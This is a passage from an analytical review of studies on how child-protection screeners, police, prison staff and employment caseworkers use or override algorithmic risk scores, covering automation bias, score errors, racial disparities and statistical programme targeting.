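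The detailed estimates also don't match the summary well. With all statistical controls, access to the score lowered the investigation rate for very-low-risk children by 3.7 percentage points, which is not distinguishable from zero. The same model implies a rise of almost 5 points for high-risk children. The estimated effects on later reports about the same children differ in direction depending on the comparison. The study is decent evidence that the score did not transform decisions in this county, but it doesn't reliably show which decisions the score changed.

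The screen put each score into one of five coloured categories, and children just above a boundary had almost the same predicted risk as those just below it. The study found that most boundaries made no difference to whether teams investigated, but teams were more likely to investigate children just above the boundary between orange ("high") and red ("very high"). If that result holds up, staff were responding to the colour rather than to a difference in risk.

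### Scores during an investigation

Other agencies use scores once an investigation is under way. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny, received a score alongside the usual records. The scores did affect decisions: children at the highest predicted risk were more likely to enter foster care or receive services, while little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence of wider racial disparities.

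Fewer reports are a good sign, but an ambiguous one. Part of the fall could result directly from the extra foster placements, because children in foster care are away from the parents whom someone might otherwise have reported. The number of reports also doesn't show whether those placements were good for the children.

An earlier study, *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann 2024), covers far more places but has a weaker design. It matched more than a million investigations from before and after 121 counties in eight states adopted such tools. The most common tool flagged children whose predicted risk of another confirmed case of maltreatment within a year was above 50%. When a child was flagged, the caseworker usually went through the evidence again and a supervisor independently reviewed the file.

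After adoption, investigators confirmed maltreatment about 1% less often overall. Confirmations fell among Black and Hispanic children and among those at relatively low risk, but rose among high-risk children, many of whose families depended on public assistance. Repeat confirmations did not fall, although preventing them was one of the tools' purposes. Effects varied by county. The tools were not randomly assigned, so other changes at the time may explain part of these results. A flag also triggered extra reviews, so the study cannot separate the score's influence from that of a second look at the file.

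### Why the results differ

The stage of the decision probably explains some of the variation. A screening team can only choose whether and how to investigate, and it knows little beyond the call and the records. A supervisor in an ongoing investigation can arrange services or a foster placement, so a score that changes the supervisor's mind can affect the family much more.

It is harder to say whether staff should have to use the score, because none of these studies randomly assigned some staff to mandatory use and others to voluntary use. Teams in the Grimon and Mills trial consulted it voluntarily and often, and children seem to have benefited. In Haim and Vaithianathan's county, voluntary use grew over time but the effects faded, so staff can look at a score without being influenced by it. None of the studies randomly assigned training either. Grimon and Mills think it mattered that staff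 understood what the score left out, which is plausible, but everyone in their trial had received the training.

The choice of outcome also matters, and it leads the researchers to opposite advice. Haim and Vaithianathan found that the score predicted removals better than the teams' decisions did. They suggest that agencies could investigate every high-scoring case by default unless the team gives reasons not to. Grimon and Mills looked at hospital visits and concluded that requiring such investigations would add little once teams could see the score. Hospital visits are the more relevant measure here, because a team may investigate a family without expecting a removal. It may have a legal duty to investigate, or hope that an early visit will make removal unnecessary. A comparison based on removals would count a successful visit of that kind as a wrong prediction.

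## Records of how often officials overrule the algorithm

An agency that stores both the software's recommendation and the final decision can count how often officials overrule the software across all its cases, without running a trial. The count alone rarely shows whether the overrides were right. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is an exception, because a software fault gave call screeners some wrong risk scores and researchers later worked out what the correct scores would have been.

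### A "mandatory" label that supervisors often overrode

Reports with a placement score of 18 or more carried the "mandatory screen-in" label, but supervisors could still close them if they documented their reasons. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) report in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* that supervisors screened out 21% of the children with the label. De-Arteaga and colleagues put the figure at 34% of cases. The two studies cover different periods, and Cheng and colleagues count each child separately, so a report about four siblings counts four times. Since two studies of one office can differ this much, comparing override rates across agencies requires even more care.

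### What screeners did with wrong scores

When the software looked up a family's history during a call, some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the model could treat a family with a long record as if it had none. Screeners did not know about the fault, but they could still open the correct records themselves.

De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the score screeners saw with a score recalculated from the correct inputs. The two were usually the same or very close. Where they differed, the researchers could compare reports that looked equally risky on the screen but should have had different scores. Screeners who simply followed the displayed score would have investigated these reports at the same rate, whatever their correct scores.

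The researchers first checked that staff were using the tool. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it introduced the tool in August 2016, but which reports it chose changed. Among reports whose correct score met the mandatory threshold, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Staff followed wrong scores less readily than right ones. They investigated 66% of all reports that carried the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low, staff investigated high-risk reports about as often as if the label had appeared. They corrected much less for scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale.

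Staff still followed more than half of the mistaken labels, but this share does not measure how often they made the wrong decision. Most errors were small, so many of these reports probably had a correct score just below 18, and investigating them may have been reasonable. The recalculated score is also only a prediction. A screener whose decision fits it better has probably read the records the model should have used, but may still be wrong about the child.

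Some evidence comes from outside the model. Among investigated families with scores of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. The investigators who made those decisions never saw the scores, so the scores could not have swayed them directly. However, the investigators met only families whom the screeners had already picked out, and nobody knows what they would have found in the rest.

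The screeners did not need to notice the fault to correct for it. A screener who finds four earlier investigations in a file may well recommend another, whatever the score. This protects the child in that case, but nobody learns that the software is broken. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, date the repair to February 2019, two and a half years after the launch.

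### Experienced and newer staff

De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that the screeners caught wrong scores partly because they had learned the job before the tool existed. If so, that ability might disappear as those people left. Cheng and Chouldechova (a different Cheng from the first author of the study of racial disparities) tested this with 28,736 reports from December 2016 to December 2019. They compared 11 senior screeners, who had handled at least 300 reports both before and after the tool's launch, with 16 junior screeners hired after the launch and 49 temporary staff.

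Newer staff followed the score slightly more closely. For otherwise similar reports, each extra point on the score raised the chance of an investigation by 0.8 percentage points with a senior screener and 1.1 with a junior one. Over the whole scale, from 1 to 20, that comes to about 15 percentage points for senior staff and 21 for junior staff. Temporary staff resembled the senior group. Senior screeners also recommended more investigations at every score.

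But seniority made no clear difference to how staff handled wrong scores. When the score was too low, all three groups investigated more often than they did for similar reports correctly given the same score, by about 12 percentage points overall. When the score was too high, the rate fell by only about 4 points. Human review therefore protected children from falsely low scores much better than it protected families from falsely high ones. Cheng and Chouldechova plausibly suggest that staff may care more about missing a child in danger than about an unnecessary investigation.

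These results suggest that losing experienced staff is less worrying than De-Arteaga and colleagues feared, at least over three years. Junior screeners had access to the same records and worked alongside people who knew how to read them. The results might be different in an office where nobody had ever worked without the score.

### Did staff or the tool narrow the racial gap?

Cheng and colleagues compared what staff actually did with what would have happened if the algorithm had decided alone. They assumed that every child with a corrected score of 15 or more would then have been investigated. They also looked at the period before the tool was introduced.

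| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff without the tool, January 2015 to July 2016 | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Staff with the tool, August 2016 to May 2018 | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| Algorithm alone, same period as staff with the tool (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |

The cutoff of 15 produces one of the largest gaps for the algorithm, but staff had a smaller gap than the algorithm at every cutoff the researchers tried.

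Staff disagreed with the hypothetical rule in both directions. Of all Black children, they declined to investigate 22.3% whom the rule would have selected and investigated 13.1% whom it would not have selected. For white children, the figures were 17.6% and about 19.5%. (The paper's text gives 29.5% for the latter, but its totals imply 19.5%.) The investigation rate was therefore about 9 percentage points lower for Black children and 2 points higher for white children than it would have been under the rule.

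To find out why, the researchers observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in July 2021. One caseworker wanted to close a report with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody, so visiting the family would achieve nothing. Six caseworkers and three supervisors thought the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services and too low if they had little. Five caseworkers said they allowed for racial bias in who gets reported, while other staff said they did not consider race. One supervisor said the narrower racial gap was an unintended outcome.

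These explanations fit the numbers, but they came three years after the decisions, from staff who were using a later version of the tool and had just seen figures on the gap. Overrides can also narrow the gap without good judgement. Staff departed from the rule for about 36% of children, and reversing its decisions for a random 36% would have shrunk the gap even further, to less than 6 points. The study therefore shows that removing staff would probably have widened the gap, but not that their individual overrides were fair or correct. On the outcomes the tool predicts, their decisions were slightly less accurate than the rule's (46.5% against 51%). Staff told the researchers they were mainly looking for immediate dangers, which those outcomes measure badly.

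Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, instead compared reports about Black and white children before and after the county introduced the tool, using data from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Among reports with scores of 18 to 20, it fell by 6 points, about 65% of the earlier gap for those reports.

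Rittenhouse and colleagues credit much of this to the default for high scores, which left screeners less room to follow their own inclinations. The narrower gap does not seem to have come from overlooking more children. The share of reports that the county closed but that were followed by a child entering care within six months fell from 1.5% to 1.2% for white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children.

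The county introduced the tool everywhere at once, so another change in 2016 could explain part of the result. The overall gap fell sharply in the first year and then partly returned, although the improvement among high-risk reports lasted. The estimate for those reports is smaller than in a 2023 version of the study, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites as finding an 83% reduction. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool and disclose continuing business interests in this kind of work.

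The two studies compare staff using software with different alternatives, so their findings about fairness can both be right. Cheng and colleagues compare it with software alone, which matters to a county thinking of removing its screeners, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compare it with screeners alone, which matters to a county thinking of buying a tool. Staff and software together can have a smaller gap than either would have alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the algorithm-only comparison is purely theoretical, because nobody designed the tool to work without people. That is true of Allegheny County, but a stronger default moves an office some way towards letting the algorithm decide alone.

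The county has kept the default but now calls it the "high-risk protocol". It applies when the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household, and the screener sees that label instead of a number. A "low-risk protocol" recommends closing the report. Screeners need a supervisor's approval to close a high-risk report but not to investigate a low-risk one, so the two override rates would differ even if staff trusted both labels equally.

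### Two Spanish systems with 95% agreement

Recorded overrides are much rarer in some other systems. Employment counsellors in Poland changed fewer than 1% of the categories that software assigned to jobseekers, and officials using two tools in Spain agreed with them about 95% of the time.

Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man who has attacked his partner will do so again. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) describes how it works. An officer goes through a form with the woman and marks each item (there were 39 in the version then published) as present or absent. A formula turns the answers into a risk level, which determines the protection she gets, from occasional checks to a guard at her home. Officers can raise the level by hand if they think the danger is greater. A 2014 study found that officers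 kept the automatic result in 95% of cases.

The 95% agreement rate is for the 2014 formula and is weak evidence of how officers treat the two redesigns since then. In March 2019 the police adopted a new form with a second calculation for the risk of a lethal attack, which can raise the risk level automatically. The number of high-risk cases almost doubled. The Interior Ministry has since introduced a successor, VioGén 2.

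Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit that began in 2021, repeats the 95% figure and concludes that the decision is in effect left to the algorithm. This may be right, but two features of VioGén would produce high agreement even if officers were careful. AlgorithmWatch describes only a power to raise the risk level, so an officer who thinks the level is too high has no override to record. Officers also supply the answers that produce the score, so one who senses serious danger may mark a doubtful item as present, and the level will match the officer's view without an override. In Allegheny County, by contrast, the software takes its inputs from existing records.

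There are also reasons to suspect that officers really did defer to the algorithm. Few had specialist training in violence against women, and some critics told AlgorithmWatch that other officers relied blindly on the result. In February 2018 an officer recorded a low risk for a woman who had brought recordings of her husband's threats, including "We will all end up dead and me in jail". A judge, relying partly on that assessment, refused to bar him from seeing their two daughters, and he killed the girls seven months later. The case shows how much an unchallenged low score can matter, but not how often officers miss such evidence.

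RisCanvi, the Catalan prison service's tool, estimates risks such as violent reoffending and helps staff decide on temporary leave and parole. By 2022 it affected about 7,713 people, according to an Eticas audit that Euronews (2024) reported. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* explains that psychologists, social workers and other staff interview each inmate about every six months and enter up to 43 risk factors. The software rates the risk as low, medium or high, and one of about a hundred "validators" decides whether that rating fits the information.

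The 95% agreement figure for RisCanvi is an estimate from an interview, not a published count. Jordi Camps, a Catalan justice official, told AlgorithmWatch that validators and the algorithm, by then in its third version, agree "in 95% of cases, if not more". The Catalan justice department told the newspaper Ara that an external audit it commissioned in 2023 had found a "robust predictive capacity". That finding concerns the algorithm's accuracy and doesn't show whether validators open the files before agreeing with it.

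The legal scholar Martínez Cristóbal argues that automation bias has led professionals using VioGén and RisCanvi to disregard their own judgement. The agreement rates are consistent with that view, but they could also mean that the tools mostly reach the conclusions staff would have reached anyway.

### Telling justified agreement from deference

Following up the cases is one way to decide between these explanations. If overrides reflect useful knowledge, people whom officials move to a higher risk level should later do worse than those they leave at the original level. *Risk Assessment Overrides*, a study of corrections officers who can change the supervision level that a risk tool assigns, found no improvement in prediction from their changes. In that setting, a higher override rate would not have indicated better review.

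Outcomes are harder to interpret when the decision affects them, since an override that leads the police to prevent an attack will look like a false alarm. Some outcomes are also rare. López Ossorio, the psychologist in charge of VioGén, estimates the chance that a woman will be killed after reporting abuse at about one in ten thousand, so even a large police force would have few deaths from which to judge its officers' overrides. And a forecast can be reasonable even if the event never happens. Official figures from 2014 imply that more than four in five inmates whom RisCanvi rated medium or high risk did not reoffend, but a validator could hardly have known beforehand which ones.

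Much of this difficulty goes away when errors are known, because it is then possible to check whether staff override wrong recommendations more often than right ones. The Allegheny fault happened to allow this comparison, and planting errors, as the EDPS checklist suggests, would also allow it. Outsiders cannot easily make this comparison for VioGén. According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), the Spanish government had not released comprehensive data on VioGén's effectiveness and had refused an outside audit of the algorithm.

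An agency can also ask staff to record their own judgement before they see the score. Suppose two offices each handle 1,000 cases and end up agreeing with the software in 950. In the first, staff had already reached the same conclusion as the software in all 950 and kept their own view in the other 50. In the second, they had reached it in only 500 and switched to the software's answer in another 450. Both offices have a 95% agreement rate, but only the second defers to the software. Whether that deference is wrong depends on how many of the 450 switches were improvements, and establishing that requires data on outcomes or known errors.

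Allegheny County has come close to keeping such a record. Cheng and colleagues describe caseworkers who assessed risk and safety and made a recommendation before they ran the tool. The county's human services department also cites an early study in which screeners' decisions followed their own ratings of risk and safety more closely than the tool's score. This suggests the screeners used independent judgement, if they did not adjust their ratings after seeing the score.

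Even a first judgement that staff cannot edit may miss some of the tool's influence. Grimon and Mills found signs that a score helped screening teams in Colorado make better choices without making them agree with it more often. Comparing first and final answers would show that someone had changed their mind, but not whether they were following the score or had reread the file after seeing it.

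## How child protection screeners talk about and reason with risk scores

Eiermann and colleagues studied how staff reach screening decisions, which override records don't show, by transcribing videos of screening meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, made soon after the county introduced its risk score. The 41 usable recordings cover 207 reports of maltreatment. They were part of the county's randomised trial, so only some teams could see a score. Those teams looked at it, commented on it and almost always kept the decision they had already made.

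### Why the score came last

Each morning, teams of at least one supervisor and two caseworkers went through the previous day's reports. They first looked up each family's history in child protection and court records, which took about 3 minutes on average. They then read the new report (4.5 minutes) and discussed it until they reached a provisional decision (just under 3 minutes). Teams in the treatment group opened the tool only after reaching that decision.

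The average report took about 12 minutes in all, but some took 1 minute and others 40. The quick ones typically concerned families with no history and allegations that clearly fell short of the legal threshold. Most reports were harder because callers left out important details, parents in custody disputes accused each other, or a long family history could be difficult to relate to the new allegation.

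The county deliberately showed teams the score last. The Centre for Social Data Analytics describes a four-week pilot in which teams tried both orders. Seeing the score first might save time and make staff less likely to interpret it to fit a view they had already formed. The worry was that a team that saw a high score first would order an investigation without thinking further. Showing the score last guards against this automation bias, but the team has already made up its mind when it sees the score.

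### How teams reacted

When the score matched their decision, teams noted it and moved on. One caseworker explained that "you're good" as long as the score is not the opposite of what you decided. The researchers never saw anyone question a score that agreed with the team. Agreement was less reassuring than it seemed, because the model relies on the family's past contact with child protection and public benefits, and the team had just read much of the same history, so the two could easily agree.

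Scores in the middle of the scale annoyed people. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called such scores "useless". After a long discussion of a complicated case, a score of 8 left the team as unsure as before. The screen also showed the chance of removal from home for each score, which was less than 5% for scores below 9, but the researchers heard nobody discuss it. The 8 therefore meant that removal was very unlikely, although a child can need a visit without being likely to enter care.

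Teams talked most about scores that conflicted with their own judgment. They usually looked for reasons the model was wrong instead of reopening the decision. They argued that it put too much weight on the past or on particular risk factors, or that it lacked information about the family's situation. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the concerns about a parent's substance use were old and the agency had already investigated them. Another closed a neglect report, also with a 19, after a caseworker pointed out that the child did not sound malnourished, had soap to wash with and had got home from school.

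Some of these explanations were correct. The model did not use the new report, as staff had learned in a three-hour training session. Other explanations were mistaken. Teams could see the parents' court records and tended to assume, wrongly, that the model used them too. In one case, staff thought a score was too high "because of the alcohol", but the model did not use the allegations in the new report.

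Farley, Loper and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies*, used seven observations and 26 interviews to describe a similar routine at two county agencies. Supervisors opened the tool, and the team compared the prediction with its own discussion. Staff, especially supervisors, valued the extra information, but said they did not understand the score well and that it fitted poorly with the content of reports and with legal requirements.

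One possible answer to the complaint about missing context is software that reads text. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, tested this idea on caseworkers' notes from a large Canadian child welfare agency. Their language model could help track a family's progress, but it missed developments that took social work judgement to recognise, which is where staff would have wanted help. They used Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, so current models may well do better. The study also did not observe caseworkers using the software.

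Language models also increasingly write such notes. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) discusses interviews with social workers who use AI transcription. The time they spent checking its output varied enormously. If nobody checks the notes properly, a later reviewer may compare a risk score with text that contains another program's mistakes.

### Two decisions that changed

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In one, a report alleged physical abuse but lacked crucial information, and the team decided to close it. Then they saw a score of 16, and one caseworker urged the others to reconsider. The child had lacerations that might have come from scratching, but nobody could rule out abuse, and the team changed its decision.

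The score contained no information about the lacerations. The team had first treated the missing information as a reason to close the report, but after seeing the score, they treated it as a reason to investigate. That may have been sensible, since a troubling family history can make an innocent explanation less likely, or it may have been a nervous reaction to a high number. We can't tell which from the discussion alone, because it doesn't show what an investigator would find.

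The other case involved an allegation of sexual abuse. The team had decided to close the report because the child already had another one open. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker no longer felt comfortable closing the report. The team messaged the colleagues handling the open report and proposed a single investigation.

Both changes were towards investigation. In another meeting, staff worried that a supervisor would see a report's score and overturn their decision to close it. They had some reason to worry, since the Centre for Social Data Analytics describes a plan for managers to review high-scoring reports that teams wanted to close. A team with that review in mind may investigate to protect itself, whether or not it trusts the score.

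Two changes in 207 reports is a rate of about 1%, but the rate among teams that saw a score must be higher because many teams saw none. Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether scores predicted screening decisions and found no significant association (p = 0.72). They take this as confirmation that scores rarely made staff reconsider, but it is fairly weak confirmation because the margin of error is wide. The odds of an investigation at a score of 20 could be anywhere from about a sixth of the odds at a score of 1 to three times as high. The result also would not rule out the kind of benefit that Grimon and Mills found without any rise in agreement. The transcripts are stronger evidence because they record what the team had decided before it looked at the score.

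### Guessing at the formula in Allegheny County

Douglas County's teams had some training in what the score meant, but Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, found that most screeners in Allegheny County knew very little about their tool after years of using it. They spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. Several of the researchers also worked on Cheng and colleagues' study of the racial gap, and the staff numbers match, so the two papers probably draw on the same visits and should not count as independent evidence.

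The county publishes detailed documentation of the model on the web. Yet it deliberately told its own screeners little, for fear that they would adjust what they entered to get the score they wanted. Staff worked out their own theories instead. They bet on what a score would be, talked over the surprising ones, and sometimes ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. Kawakami and colleagues compared their theories with the published description of the model:

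| What staff believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Repeated reports about a family raise the score | Correct |
| Younger alleged victims get higher scores | Largely correct |
| The more people a report names, the higher the score | Partly correct: more parents, alleged perpetrators or victims raise it, but more children lower it |
| Contact with public services raises the score | Partly correct: substance abuse records raise it slightly, but the model stopped using welfare records in November 2018 |
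| The allegation makes little or no difference (some staff) | Wrong since 2018, when the model began to use the broad type of allegation |

Staff used these theories to judge whether a score was too high. Separated parents sometimes report each other repeatedly, which raises the score, and a screener who discounts it for that reason has understood the model correctly. But a screener who discounts a score because the family has many children is mistaken, because the number of children lowered the score. No one's theory explained why, when one supervisor ran the same report several times, the score fell from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs.

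Secrecy did not entirely prevent staff from adjusting their entries. One participant, who believed that the type of allegation counted, did not want to enter too many allegations if they would raise the score unfairly. Override records do not show adjustments like this, because the screener's opinion is already part of the score and the final decision looks like agreement with it.

Allegheny staff also felt pressure to agree with the tool. They knew an analytics team met monthly to discuss how often they overrode the mandatory label, and some said they had followed high scores against their own judgement so that nobody could accuse them of ignoring the tool. Staff had to write an explanation when they overrode the label, and several saw no point in writing one because the replies to their feedback were mostly explanations of why the score was right.

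### What observers see and what they miss

One Allegheny screener told the researchers that the score had never changed their recommendation. But the researchers watched this screener switch from closing a report to recommending an investigation after seeing a high score, saying "I have to recommend it". The score was below the threshold for the mandatory label. Interviews alone would have suggested that the tool didn't influence this screener, and in outcome data the case would have looked like ordinary agreement with the score. The researchers could tell that the screener had wanted to do something else and felt obliged to comply only because they observed the decision.

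This also helps explain a contradiction in the evidence from Allegheny County. Most staff told Kawakami and colleagues that the score played a minor part in their decisions. The county's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* reports that decisions moved closer to predicted risk after the county adopted the tool. Both can be true if staff underestimate the score's influence on them, or if they follow the score without believing in it.

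These observations have limits. The Allegheny researchers saw staff use the score in only 21 decisions, so much of what they report comes from interviews. In Douglas County, staff knew that researchers would study the videos, and one said "this is why they're watching us". Eiermann and colleagues doubt that staff censored themselves much, because they chatted freely about their private lives and did not know the research questions. That is somewhat reassuring, but staff could still have followed the official procedure more carefully than usual. The researchers also could not track individuals across meetings, so a few sceptics may have raised most of the objections.

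Douglas County was also an unusual setting, a wealthy suburb of Denver with a poverty rate of 3.7%. The recordings date from the tool's first months, before the county updated it and before meetings moved online during the pandemic. Staff might come to rely on a score as they get used to it, or they might stop paying attention to it, as may have happened in the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied. Baron and colleagues found that scores did change decisions in Northampton County.

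### Expertise or selective adherence?

The Douglas County teams criticised scores that contradicted their own judgement and accepted scores that agreed with it. This appears to be selective adherence. Their objections applied equally to the scores they accepted, since a low score that supports closing a report leaves out the caller's account just as a high one does.

An expert might behave in much the same way, though, because people with good evidence of their own have little reason to look for faults in a second opinion unless it disagrees with them. Sometimes they know what is wrong with the score. Staff in Allegheny County overrode a high score that seemed to come mainly from a father's records, because they knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. Other explanations are more debatable. A worker quoted by Cheng and colleagues said that someone's time in prison ten years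 ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". That may be true of a particular family, but whether old records help to predict harm is an empirical question.

One clue in the transcripts is when a reason first came up. If a team had discussed a parent's recovery before opening the tool, the recovery was part of its assessment. If nobody mentioned it until the tool showed a score of 19, it looks more like an excuse. But a reason can be true or false whenever it comes up. To find out whether the reasons were good, researchers would need to know what later happened to the children, and whether the team would have raised the same objection to a score it liked.

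Douglas County came close to such a test before the launch, when staff held mock meetings about real past reports. They made a decision, saw the score, discussed whether to change their minds and then learned what had happened to the family. If researchers repeated this exercise and secretly altered some of the scores, teams with expertise should reject the altered scores more often than the unaltered ones. The software fault in Allegheny County created roughly this situation by accident, and the result suggests that the same people can be skilled at spotting scores that are too low but much less skilled at spotting ones that are too high.

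## Caseworkers compared with statistical rules in assigning jobseekers to programmes

Social security records show month by month whether a jobseeker found work, whereas it is often impossible to tell whether a child protection screener was right to close a report. Economists have used these records to study how well employment caseworkers, often called counsellors, choose training and other programmes for their clients. In Switzerland and Belgium, caseworkers' choices did about as well as random assignment. Economists estimated that statistical rules would have done better, but in the more recent studies the advantage was small unless the agency also expanded its most effective programme.

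### Who is at risk and who would gain

Profiling software estimates how likely a jobseeker is to stay unemployed without help, while targeting software estimates how the person would do in each available programme. Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009) express this difference mathematically in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*. Y(r) is the number of months a jobseeker would work after programme r, with r = 0 for no programme, and X is the information in the person's file. Profiling estimates E[Y(0) | X], the average number of months that people with the same information would work without a programme. Targeting estimates E[Y(r) | X] for every option and recommends the one with the highest value.

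The person at highest risk is not necessarily the one who would gain most. Suppose an office has one place on a course and three candidates:

| Jobseeker | Chance of a job within a year without the course | Chance with the course | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20% | 22% | 2 |
| Ben | 45% | 65% | 20 |
| Carla | 85% | 80% | −5 |

Profiling favours Anna for the place, but Ben would gain ten times as much from it. Carla would be worse off on the course because people on courses spend less time looking for work, which economists call the lock-in effect.

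How far the jobseekers at highest risk differ from those who would gain most depends partly on how an agency measures risk. *Priority to unemployed immigrants?* (Cockx, Lechner and Bollens, 2019) studied training in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. Without training, the jobseekers who gained most from it could expect to work only 13 of the next 30 months, compared with 19 for those who gained least. But they also had very little past unemployment, because many were recent migrants who had hardly been in the Belgian labour market. Giving priority to people with the longest records of unemployment would have achieved only about a third of the improvement that the best rule offered.

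### Scoring assignments that nobody made

Records show what happened to a jobseeker who took a computer course, but not how the same person would have done on a language course. Economists estimate the missing outcome from people of similar age, education and work history who took the language course. With estimates for every person in every programme, they can compare three ways of assigning places: the caseworkers' actual choices, a random draw with the same number of places, and a rule designed to maximise the total estimated outcome.

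*What is the Value Added by Caseworkers?*, by Lechner and Smith, compares caseworkers with statistical rules in assigning Swiss jobseekers to programmes in 1998. The published version reports that caseworkers achieved roughly the same employment rate as random assignment, and that statistical rules did substantially better even with limited places. Lechner and Smith suggest that caseworkers may not know which programme works for whom, that they may be pursuing another goal, such as giving the most expensive help to the worst-off, or that the federal government's minimum participation requirements may have distorted their choices.

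Two newer studies use a causal forest, a machine learning method that combines many decision trees to find out for whom a programme works better or worse. In *From Average Effects to Targeted Assignment*, Mascolo, Bearth and colleagues (2024) analysed about 148,000 people in Switzerland who became unemployed in 2014 or early 2015, and counted the months each person worked in the third year after the programme began. Cockx and colleagues followed people in Flanders for 30 months after training started.

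| Who assigns the places | Swiss citizens and permanent residents, months worked out of 12 | Temporary residents of Switzerland, months worked out of 12 | Flanders, months worked out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 9.04 | 7.99 | 16.1 |
| Random draw | 9.02 | 7.99 | 16.1 |
| Simple rule with three questions, existing places | 9.07 | 7.95 | 16.3 |
| Best rule, existing places | 9.15 | 8.08 | 16.4 |
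| Best rule, unlimited places | 9.52 | 8.59 | 19.4 |

With the existing number of programme places, the best rule would have given Swiss citizens and permanent residents about three more days of work each in the third year. Much of this gain probably came from sending fewer people to basic courses, such as training in how to apply for jobs, which slightly reduced employment. The rule would have sent 2% of this group to these courses, compared with the 19% sent by caseworkers. The estimated gain may be a little too high, because the rule put 11% of people on training courses where caseworkers had put 6%. The rule's shares for three of the four programmes match the limits for temporary residents, so the researchers may have applied the wrong limits.

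The average Flemish gain also looks small, at about nine days over 30 months, but only 6% of jobseekers took one of the three kinds of training in the study. Among people whom the rule would have moved into or out of a programme, time in work would have risen by 14% to 19%, depending on how the rule rationed places. That is a sizeable improvement, and the agency would not have to pay for more training. The estimates for individuals are imprecise, though, because only 3,640 people took these programmes, and Cockx and colleagues warn that reliable ones need much larger samples.

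The last row of the table reflects budgets more than judgement. In Switzerland, the best rule without limits would have put almost everyone on a temporary wage subsidy, which tops up the pay of people who take a temporary job paying less than their unemployment benefit. Behncke and colleagues left such subsidies out of the recommendations they tested because a caseworker usually cannot assign one until the jobseeker has found a job. The estimates also assume that one person's programme does not affect anyone else's chances. Mascolo and colleagues reasonably consider this plausible for programmes that are small relative to the labour market, but it would be much less plausible if nearly every unemployed person had a subsidised wage. They recommend expanding the subsidy gradually.

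The three-question rules were meant to be simple enough for caseworkers to understand and trust. In Flanders, such a rule achieved nearly 80% of the best rule's employment gain for people whose assignment changed, but it used country of birth and knowledge of Dutch. Cockx and colleagues acknowledge that using these characteristics might not be legally or politically acceptable. In Switzerland, the simple rule gained permanent residents less than a day of employment and did slightly worse than caseworkers for temporary residents.

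### What caseworkers know that the file does not

All these comparisons assume unconfoundedness, which means that the data include everything that influenced both the caseworker's choice and the jobseeker's later success. The Swiss data are unusually rich, and include sick days during earlier unemployment and the caseworker's rating of the person's efforts to find work. But a caseworker who has met someone may also know that the person is eager to take a particular course, and the data may not include that.

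If caseworkers use such knowledge well, this method can miss it. Suppose 100 jobseekers have identical files, and a caseworker can tell which 50 would benefit from a course. She sends those 50, and 40 of them find work, as do 20 of the 50 who stay behind. An economist who sees only the files will assume that any 50 would have done as well on the course, so 60 people would also have found work if the places had been assigned at random. The caseworker's choices then look no better than chance, even if far fewer people would actually have found work under random assignment.

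Both teams tested the assumption by looking at an earlier period of unemployment. People who later joined a programme had done about as well in that period as people who did not. This suggests that the two groups were similarly employable in general, but it cannot show whether caseworkers picked the people who would gain most from a particular course. Mascolo and colleagues also cite research suggesting that personality and attitudes make little difference to such estimates once the data include a person's work history. The results suggest that caseworkers made little use of information in the files that could have helped them predict who would gain from which programme. It is less certain whether they made good use of any other information.

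There is some direct evidence that people have information that administrative data lack, though it concerns the risk of staying unemployed rather than the gain from a programme. Van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Re-Employment*, compared three forecasts of whether a newly unemployed person would have a job within six months. Jobseekers estimated their own probability, caseworkers answered yes or no, and an algorithm made a prediction from administrative data. The jobseekers' and caseworkers' forecasts sometimes contained information that the algorithm had missed. The 2024 version adds that this was true of caseworkers to a lesser extent. The comparison somewhat disadvantages caseworkers, because a yes or no carries less information than a probability. Still, it suggests that an agency could improve its forecasts cheaply by asking jobseekers what they expect.

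### Swiss caseworkers who ignored the predictions

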